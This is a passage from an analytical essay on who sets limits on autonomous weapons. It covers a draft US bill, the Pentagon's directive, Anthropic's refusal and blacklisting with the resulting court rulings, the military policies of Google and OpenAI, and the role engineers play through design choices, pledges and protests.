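The department would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the bill does not include it.

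The first two requirements, read strictly, go well beyond the directive. An operator cannot take manual control of a drone after jamming has cut the link, so the law might exclude the weapons for which armed forces most want autonomy. The Pentagon would probably argue that a timer or an automatic return counts as a fail-safe. The duty to keep records would be hard to apply to one-way drones, but it would give investigators evidence they now lack.

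The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of this technology and recommended a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. It also gave the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation a legal duty to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. That same year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough staff to do the testing.

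The text the committee approved was still a draft in July 2026. Before it could go to the president and become law, it had to pass the full Senate and be negotiated with the House of Representatives, and Congress can weaken or remove a provision at either stage.

Until a law takes effect, the directive remains the American limit. A deputy secretary of defense signed the first version in 2012 and another signed its replacement in 2023, without a vote in Congress either time. The department can therefore correct the directive easily. If tests revealed a new kind of failure, it could require a remedy within weeks, while a treaty conference might need longer than that to agree on an agenda. It could also drop the senior review, or widen the exemptions from it, just as quickly. If Congress had written the review into law, the department would need Congress to change the law first, or would have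 to rely on whatever waiver the law allowed.

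## Limits set by the companies that supply the technology

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, but it buys its most capable AI models from companies that sell mainly to civilians. These companies can refuse to supply models for some purposes, and they don't need a vote in Congress or consensus at the UN talks in Geneva to do so. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

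### How a supplier can limit the use of its product

The simplest limit is a contract term, often a usage policy, that lists uses the customer agrees to avoid. If the customer breaks the agreement, the supplier can sue or end the contract, but it first has to find out, which is difficult when an army runs the software on a secret network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was a purely contractual limit. The company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model.

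Technical safeguards work whether or not the customer keeps its word. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, or add a filter that stops them. These safeguards sometimes block legitimate users. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, and the company had to arrange a solution. The version for national security customers had a weaker safeguard, which scored prompts for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

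A supplier that runs the service itself has much more power. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk's company SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. Defence ministries have good reason to fear a supplier that can refuse service during a war.

Finally, a company can refuse to sell. The Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics promised in 2014 not to make autonomous weapons. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through other buyers. A refusal has the most effect on customers who need the supplier's continuing help.

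### How Anthropic came to be blacklisted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. While both prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it did not treat the prohibitions as a security risk at the time.

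In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the strategy as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

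Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. It argued that the law on surveillance had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department in January that the proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that partly autonomous weapons were vital and that fully autonomous ones might one day be too, and offered to work on their reliability. His objection would therefore lapse once the models were reliable enough, unlike Heyns's objection that no machine should decide to kill. In the WARBENCH tests, even the best commercial models, one of them Anthropic's, sometimes violated legal constraints, which supports Amodei's doubts about reliability.

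Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces, while invoking the Act implies that they cannot do without it.

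Amodei refused in the statement of 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

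The Pentagon said it had no interest in the uses that Anthropic was refusing to allow. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or to use "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". But a contractual ban also gives the supplier a say in what the ban covers, so the department could have reason to refuse one even on uses it did not want. For example, a company's lawyers might count a case like that of the drone that loses its marked vehicle behind a barn as autonomous warfare when the Pentagon's lawyers would not.

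Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had a more specific complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. That would have been bad for both sides, because company executives would have had to judge individual operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other part in operational decisions. Agreeing on a definition in advance, with worked examples, would have met Michael's objection better than requiring calls for permission.

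Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum from Michael. The memorandum cited the contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press. It also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record linked this exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, Michael emailed him about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

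### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic brought two cases, winning one and losing the other.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
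| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Anyone who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Any error was harmless, since Anthropic responded later |
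| Result | Label, federal ban and contractors' boycott unlawful | Label upheld, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had changed its account of the danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government relied instead on the risk that the company might poison a later version. Lin concluded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that the government's remaining reason, a lack of trust, came from the company's public criticism. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

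Lin did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Under her order, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier and end its contracts by lawful means. The order protects Anthropic from punishment but does not give it a right to sell on its own terms.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department could not keep using old versions for ever. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its foundation, yet the department had given it contracts and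 tried to expand the relationship. The department acted only when the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

That sequence explains convincingly why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's civilian business, but that order was an issue in Lin's case.

The majority's reasoning about the danger is weaker. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Only training or a filter can make a model shut down, not a sentence in a contract. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it, so they would probably notice one that refused to discuss targets. They might miss a subtler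 change. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If so, the department would also struggle to show that a weapon built on such a model was safe to field, whichever company supplied the model.

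Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes much the same criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The decision makes it riskier for companies to sell to the Pentagon with conditions attached, though it does not force any company to sell.

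The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, and it left her order in place. The courts disagree, however, about why the Pentagon acted. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, or whether a fully autonomous weapon would be lawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case,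 because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

### What Google, OpenAI and the weapons firms have promised

Google set the best-known limit of this kind. In 2018, after employees protested about its work on Project Maven, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for other technology mainly meant to injure people. It let the Maven contract expire, and other companies took over the work. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

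In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. The new principles still mention human oversight and international law. The ban had lasted less than seven years, and no one could enforce it because Google had not made the promise to any other party.

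OpenAI also relaxed its limits, but in smaller steps. Until January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. It then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons, and late that year it began working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. It announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. According to the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

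The last condition removes most of the limit the clause sets, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person in the loop. OpenAI's clause therefore only requires the Pentagon to follow its own rules, whereas Anthropic's would have added a new one.

OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared employees involved. This keeps the models out of a drone's onboard computer, but they could still be part of an autonomous weapon, since a model in a data centre could select targets and send them to a drone for as long as the radio link lasts. In an internal memorandum that the district court quotes, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's customer.

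Companies founded to make weapons start from the opposite position. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, argues that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. He is right about landmines, but buyers usually compare an autonomous drone with a piloted one. The industry isn't unanimous. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, said in 2024 that nobody wanted weapons to make the final decision to kill. Weapons firms know more than Google or OpenAI about how a weapon behaves in mud and under jamming, but they have a strong incentive to judge it reliable.

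### Whether a company should have a say

The case for company limits begins with what the supplier knows about its model. Anthropic has seen Claude fail in ways that a procurement officer may never have seen. But it knows much less about war, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not tell how often Claude made mistakes in military use. Since each side has only part of the evidence, a supplier that objects because its model is unreliable should publish the error rates behind the objection, or at least show them to the customer, and say what result would change its mind. Officers could then treat the limit as a technical one, much like the maximum load of a bridge.

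Companies also don't have to sell their technology for every purpose, and this argument doesn't depend on special expertise. Thayer (2026) partly agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a vendor that becomes essential to operations and then reserves control over lawful military uses.

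An army that knows about a supplier's restriction before it signs can buy something else or plan around it. If the supplier adds the restriction once the army depends on the product, soldiers may die because of it. Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and the Pentagon asked to change them. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. On these facts Thayer's objection is not very strong, though it would be strong if a company tightened its terms during a war.

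The democratic objection, that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but cannot remove Amodei, is harder to answer. A right to refuse protects companies whether their reasons are good or bad, so anyone who approves of Anthropic's refusal should also consider Musk's, in which one businessman decided how far an invaded country could carry its counter-attack.

Still, this objection supports a government's right to choose its weapons and find willing suppliers, but it doesn't show that the government may punish an unwilling one. "All lawful uses" was also less democratic than it sounds, because Congress had passed no law requiring a person to approve each attack. For autonomous weapons, the phrase therefore meant roughly whatever the department's own policy allowed. If Congress did pass such a law, a supplier would have much less reason to set its own limit.

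Company limits are also unstable, because they depend on what a company can afford. In the district court, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect again. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen. Both may be right, since a refusal can lose one kind of customer and attract another. But a company that keeps a limit because it is good for business may drop it in a bad year, and Google's reversal shows that later management can abandon a promise without asking anyone.

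### When anyone can buy the parts

A single refusal matters little if other companies can supply the same thing. Suppose six companies could provide a suitable model, and each has a 70% chance of refusing a large contract. If they decide independently, the chance that all six refuse is only 0.7⁶, or about 12%. In reality, they watch each other. One company's refusal may encourage others to refuse, but the punishment of Anthropic probably discouraged them. Replacing a supplier does take time, and the Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

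An autonomous weapon does not need a model like Claude. The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a small Nvidia computer, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022. A competent engineering team can easily use free tools to build software that recognises propane tanks. The leading AI companies' usage policies do not affect such a weapon, and a chip maker can do little about a civilian product that passes through several resellers.

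Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the limit further. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one to process military intelligence. Meta could not switch it off. That November, Meta allowed American national security agencies to use Llama, so the prohibition no longer applied to the armed forces most likely to have obeyed it.

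A company's refusal to supply a model could make matters worse if the army switches to an inferior one. In the WARBENCH tests, large open models complied with legal constraints less often than the best commercial ones. This is a fair objection to withholding a good model from officers who review targets, but a weaker one for weapons that have to work under jamming, because they could not carry a large model anyway.

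A supplier therefore has most influence over systems that run in data centres, need frequent new versions and have few possible providers, such as the software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets for a whole campaign. It can delay these systems by months and force a public debate. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal has stopped a weapon. But after the dispute, members of Congress introduced bills that would bind the Pentagon regardless of which company supplied the software.

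## The part engineers should have in setting the limit

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked their own employers to refuse too. Their request reflects a much older idea, that the people who build a machine should have some part in deciding what it may do in war. Supporters of this idea want different things.

- Engineers should *inform* the decision. Whoever sets a limit must first hear from people who know how the weapon works, but may overrule them.
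- Engineers should *share* in the decision. Some steps, such as sending a weapon to the troops, need an engineer's agreement.
- Engineers should be able to *refuse*. Each may decline to work on a weapon without losing their job, whatever anyone else decides.

Engineers' claims to be heard, to hold a veto and to refuse the work each need a separate argument. Knowing how a weapon fails is a good reason for engineers to be heard, but it doesn't by itself justify a veto. The right to refuse rests on conscience, so an engineer can claim it without knowing more than the generals do.

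### What engineers know

The best-known appeal to engineers came soon after the Pentagon's directive of November 2012. In *Say no to killer robots*, Sharkey urged them to demand a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, because "you are the ones who know just how limited machines can be". He wrote on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *A Call to Engineers*.

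The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure that testing should minimise, and Sharkey asked how researchers could possibly do that. An engineer who has to write the test plan will notice this problem, which an official may miss. Sharkey also warned that nobody can predict what will happen when two armed machines meet and neither side knows the other's algorithm, a problem that tests of one weapon at a time will miss.

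Some of what he said engineers knew is now out of date. He wrote that no computer could tell civilians from combatants, but image recognition has improved enormously since then. This is a reason to ask engineers again, with each new version, what machines can and can't do.

Engineers can advise on the limit only if they know what the system is for. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who saw "huge risks" in supplying general-purpose models that nobody had trained or evaluated for military purposes. The researcher also said that models like Google's Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on a drone. A defence ministry ought to hear both points. But many of the researcher's colleagues did not know that Google had signed a military contract, and they could not see how the Pentagon used their work on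 a classified network. A duty to consult engineers therefore has to include telling at least some of them what their system will do, and giving them security clearances if necessary.

### Three design choices that set the limit

Engineers also set limits without being asked, because a weapon's software has to do something in every situation, including situations its buyer never mentioned.

Take the confidence threshold, the score at which a weapon treats an object as a target. Suppose one wrongful attack is as bad as missing *k* enemy vehicles, and the model gives an object a probability *p* of being an enemy vehicle. Attacking risks a wrongful attack with probability 1 − p, and holding fire risks a miss with probability p. Attacking is the lesser harm only if

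p > k × (1 − p), or in other words p > k ÷ (k + 1)

Anyone who sets a threshold has therefore chosen a value of *k*, whether or not they have thought about it.

| Threshold | Missed enemy vehicles that count as much as one wrongful attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Common machine-learning software sets the threshold for a yes-or-no question at 0.5 unless someone changes it. An engineer who leaves that setting alone treats destroying a milk tanker and killing its driver as no worse than missing a rocket launcher. That comparison assumes that the scores are accurate and that all wrongful attacks are equally bad, though some are worse than others. Even if the commander can adjust the threshold in the field, engineers still decide how low it can go and whether the screen shows the expected number of wrongful attacks next to it.

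A remotely operated aircraft also needs a rule for what to do when its radio link fails. In Technology and Society, Cummings gives the example of the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, which lands itself at an emergency airfield. An armed drone could do the same, or it could circle and wait, continue to a target its operator has already approved, or start looking for a target itself. A drone programmed to look for its own target becomes an autonomous weapon as soon as the enemy jams its link.

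Someone must also decide how long a radio link must be silent before it counts as lost. Links often drop out for a moment, so if the limit is one second, drones will abandon many missions needlessly. If the limit is a minute, a drone flying at 40 metres a second will cover 2.4 kilometres with nobody in control before the rule applies.

The remaining choice is what happens when an operator does not answer in time. Suppose operators take 20 seconds on average to answer a request to attack, and their times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of random waiting times. The share of requests still unanswered after *t* seconds is

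e^(−t/20)

When an engineer cuts the timer from 60 seconds to 30, the share of requests that run out of time rises from 5% to 22%, which takes another 17 decisions in every 100 away from the operator. If the weapon holds fire when the operator doesn't answer, up to 17 more targets escape, but if it attacks by default, it makes 17 more attacks that nobody approved.

Engineers will make such choices by default unless the buyer makes them first. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision Making* (2021), from the American defence research organisation CNA, describes how the buyer can do this. It phrases each risk as a question, which the buyer can rewrite as a "shall statement", a contract requirement that testers can check. For example, "Does the drone hold fire if nobody answers?" becomes "The drone shall hold fire if nobody answers within 60 seconds." Commanders can also use the questions as a checklist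 before a mission. Both uses give the moral choice back to people with the authority to make it. Those people still need engineers to tell them the choice exists, because a procurement officer who has never heard of a link timeout won't write a requirement for one.

### Whether building a weapon gives someone a say in its use

People who make these choices are partly responsible for the results. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) point out that an aircraft cannot fly without designers, manufacturers, regulators and maintenance crews. They count all these people, along with the pilot, as part of the system, and take the same view of AI.

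Engineers' shared responsibility for a weapon supports a right to refuse to build it better than it supports a vote on its limits. It is unfair to blame people for a weapon they had no choice about building. But a mechanic shares responsibility for keeping a bomber safe to fly without any say in what it bombs. Other people also have a claim to take part. In a case study of a drone that can attack autonomously, the European Defence Agency calls for many parties to be involved throughout the design, and its list of stakeholders includes the civilians around the target. If being affected gives people a say, those civilians have a stronger claim than the engineers.

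The main objection to a larger role for engineers is that technical skill doesn't give anyone the authority to decide whom a country may kill. Engineers who write about these weapons sometimes go beyond their expertise. Righetti, Pham, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in a column for a robotics magazine, criticised roboticists for largely staying out of the debate and said they had a responsibility to supply technical knowledge and establish ethical norms. They explained clearly why nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do. They also argued that letting a robot decide to kill would be an affront to human dignity even if the killing were lawful. They may be right, but roboticists are no better placed to judge that than soldiers or philosophers.

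The legal brief that more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees filed in support of Anthropic in March 2026 also mixed technical and political claims. The signers made a technical judgement that the best AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", as quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. In the same sentence they opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is mostly a political position. The signers included Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, whose opinion on reliability deserves attention, probably more than that of OpenAI's "creative community lead", who also signed.

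In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) clearly separated his moral objection to fully autonomous weapons from his technical one. He did not want them to exist at all. He also wrote that AI was not reliable enough for them even if they should exist, except perhaps to shoot down a missile already in the air when nobody could react in time. The technical objection is useful even to a general who rejects the moral one. Irpan also accepted that the government may choose its own contracts.

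The objection about authority has little force against informing or refusing, because elected officials still make the decision. It is strong against a general veto but weaker against a veto on a narrow question of fact. If officials have said that a weapon may misidentify at most one vehicle in 1,000, an engineer who refuses to certify that it meets this standard is enforcing their decision.

### What surveys of researchers have found

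Engineers disagree, so the advice a government gets may depend on which ones it asks. In autumn 2019, 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, roughly one in six of those invited, answered a survey about AI and its governance. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on software for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Respondents had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest, and much more in scientific and international organisations.

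At around the same time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 AI professionals in the United States and found that fewer than a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded research. The two results are compatible because the Georgetown survey did not ask directly about autonomous weapons. Its closest example was a headset to help soldiers on the battlefield.

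Both surveys are now old, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. They also reveal little about engineers at weapons companies. Those engineers chose that work, so a government that asked only its contractors' engineers would probably get different answers. Still, the surveys suggest that most AI researchers object to a particular kind of weapon rather than to armed forces in general.

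When engineers disagree about facts, such as how often a drone mistakes a tanker for a launcher, they can run a test, but no test will settle whether a machine should kill at all. On that question, the majority opinion among engineers carries no more weight than that of any other profession.

### What letters, pledges and protests have achieved

In 2015, thousands of researchers put their names to an open letter that asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that people could not meaningfully control. The ban would not have covered defensive weapons, such as a ship's gun. In 2017 more than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies asked the UN to act, and that November hundreds of researchers in Canada, Belgium and Australia wrote to their own governments. These appeals attracted much publicity but did not produce a treaty. The UN's formal expert group first met in 2017, but the founders'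 letter did not lead to its creation, because states had already agreed to it in December 2016.

The 2018 pledge went further, because it committed its signers regardless of what governments did. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised it. The signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed too, as did Dean.

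That pledge was tested in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and left the company because of it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that signers who stayed should explain how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or resign. In his view, not knowing how the Pentagon uses the models is no excuse, because "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Dean left in August, though Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure with the contract.

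A signer could reply that armies also use such models to plan transport, and that selling a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting a weapon. The pledge does not settle the question. Signers would have had less room to interpret it loosely if it had defined "support" and named someone to judge disputed cases.

The protest against Project Maven in 2018 is the engineers' clearest success. Nearly 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on drone footage, several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, which supports the view that those who refuse are simply replaced. Yet the protest led Google to rule out weapons work for almost seven years, and it affected the company's reputation for longer.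 In March 2026 the New York Times, quoted by Turner, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out once before.

Later protests were smaller or vaguer. Nover reports that 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, asked the company in 2024 to drop its military contracts. In late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter about AI. Paoli (2025) describes it as a broad warning about democracy, jobs and the environment, which is hard to turn into a limit on a weapon.

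The protests of 2026 were more specific. In a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (quoted in Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". After customers also protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate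 parts of it.

In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. More than 20 of them were directors, vice presidents or senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google signed a contract with the Pentagon within days. The contract says the Pentagon should not use the models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reports collected by Common Dreams.

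Former and current employees told Nolan that the later protest failed because layoffs had made engineers more cautious and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. They also said Google could point to rivals that had accepted similar terms, and to what had happened to Anthropic. The later protest also drew far fewer people. Nearly one employee in 20 signed the Maven petition. One researcher told Nolan that the April letter eventually reached about 1,000 names, but even that would be only about one in 180 of the more than 180,000 people who work for Google's parent company.

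### Whether refusing only changes who does the work

Refusal rarely stops a project that needs only ordinary skills. If 31% of a company's 1,000 researchers walk out, 690 remain, and a weapon may need only 20. Turner therefore looked for a few people whom Google could not easily replace. He organised a petition from about 250 colleagues to Dean, hoping that Dean would press Pichai to turn the contract down. Google signed the contract, but nobody outside knows whether Dean ever threatened to leave, so the approach remains largely untested. It could work only for advanced models, because plenty of engineers can build the software in a Molniya.

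Refusal might even make a weapon worse, if the engineers who leave are the careful ones. One researcher gave a version of this argument in The Conversation to explain why he had not signed the 2015 letter. He thinks AI researchers are the right people to work on the problems critics raise, such as distinction and proportionality. He suggests they start with the Australian armed forces' manual on the law, find out which of a soldier's duties a machine could perform, and either build such a machine or prove that nobody can. Governments could then base their policy on experiments. Even Russell, who wants a ban, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists owe some help to the people who risk their lives to defend them.

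This is a good argument for research that could show a weapon to be unfit, and for work on safeguards such as rules for what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. But it depends on the buyer using the results, and no armed force is known to have adopted Arkin's ethical governor. Before joining a project to make it safer, an engineer should ask who can reject their advice and decide what would make them leave.

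Hassabis has defended staying in a similar way. By Turner's account, he came to prefer mutual trust and a say in decisions to a formal board, which he thought "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner replies that an executive faces the same crunch while owning shares in the company and having friends among the people deciding. The contract supports Turner's view, since it contains no binding limit on autonomous weapons. But Google did stop bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. People inside the company may be able to stop work on an obvious weapon more easily than they can stop the sale of a general-purpose model.

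### Ways to give engineers a part

| Method | What engineers could do | What could make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in negotiations | Explain what a proposed rule would mean in practice | Governments ignore them, or choose only their contractors' staff |
| Technical standards | Write requirements that testers can check | Buyers do not require them |
| Sign-off in testing | Withhold a finding that the weapon meets its standard | A manager signs instead |
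| Professional codes | Cite a shared rule when they object | Nobody enforces the code |
| Legal protection | Refuse work or report a danger | The law covers too few cases |

It would be easy to give engineers seats in negotiations. Delegates in Geneva misunderstood each other over the word "identify" for much of a week, and an engineer could have shown them which steps a real weapon performs. Righetti and colleagues want independent experts to be available to every party, because countries without an advanced arms industry need them most. Reaching Critical Will's *Austria’s conference on autonomous weapons* reports that tech workers were heard there, but states do not negotiate the text at such a conference.

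The most developed work on standards comes from the IEEE, the international professional body for electrical engineers. Its standards association has a research group on autonomy and AI in defence, headed by Ariel Conn, who also led its report on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons, according to the Penn GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a free IEEE white paper that followed the report, is meant to help people identify the technical questions they must answer to meet legal requirements and work out who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. This guidance is useful, but it sets no requirements that a weapon could fail to meet. A standard with "shall statements" could at least require every manufacturer to disclose its weapon's threshold, its rule for a lost link and its response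 to silence. Governments that reject a treaty might accept such a standard, because it would require disclosure without banning any weapon.

Requiring engineers' signatures gives them more power only if nobody else can sign in their place. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger in the cold. Managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, who ran the booster project, refused to sign the approval, so another manager signed it. The shuttle launched, and all seven astronauts died. A rule for autonomous weapons could name the engineer who must make the technical finding and forbid anyone else to make it. In an emergency, officials could still field the weapon without that finding, but they would have to put their names to the decision.

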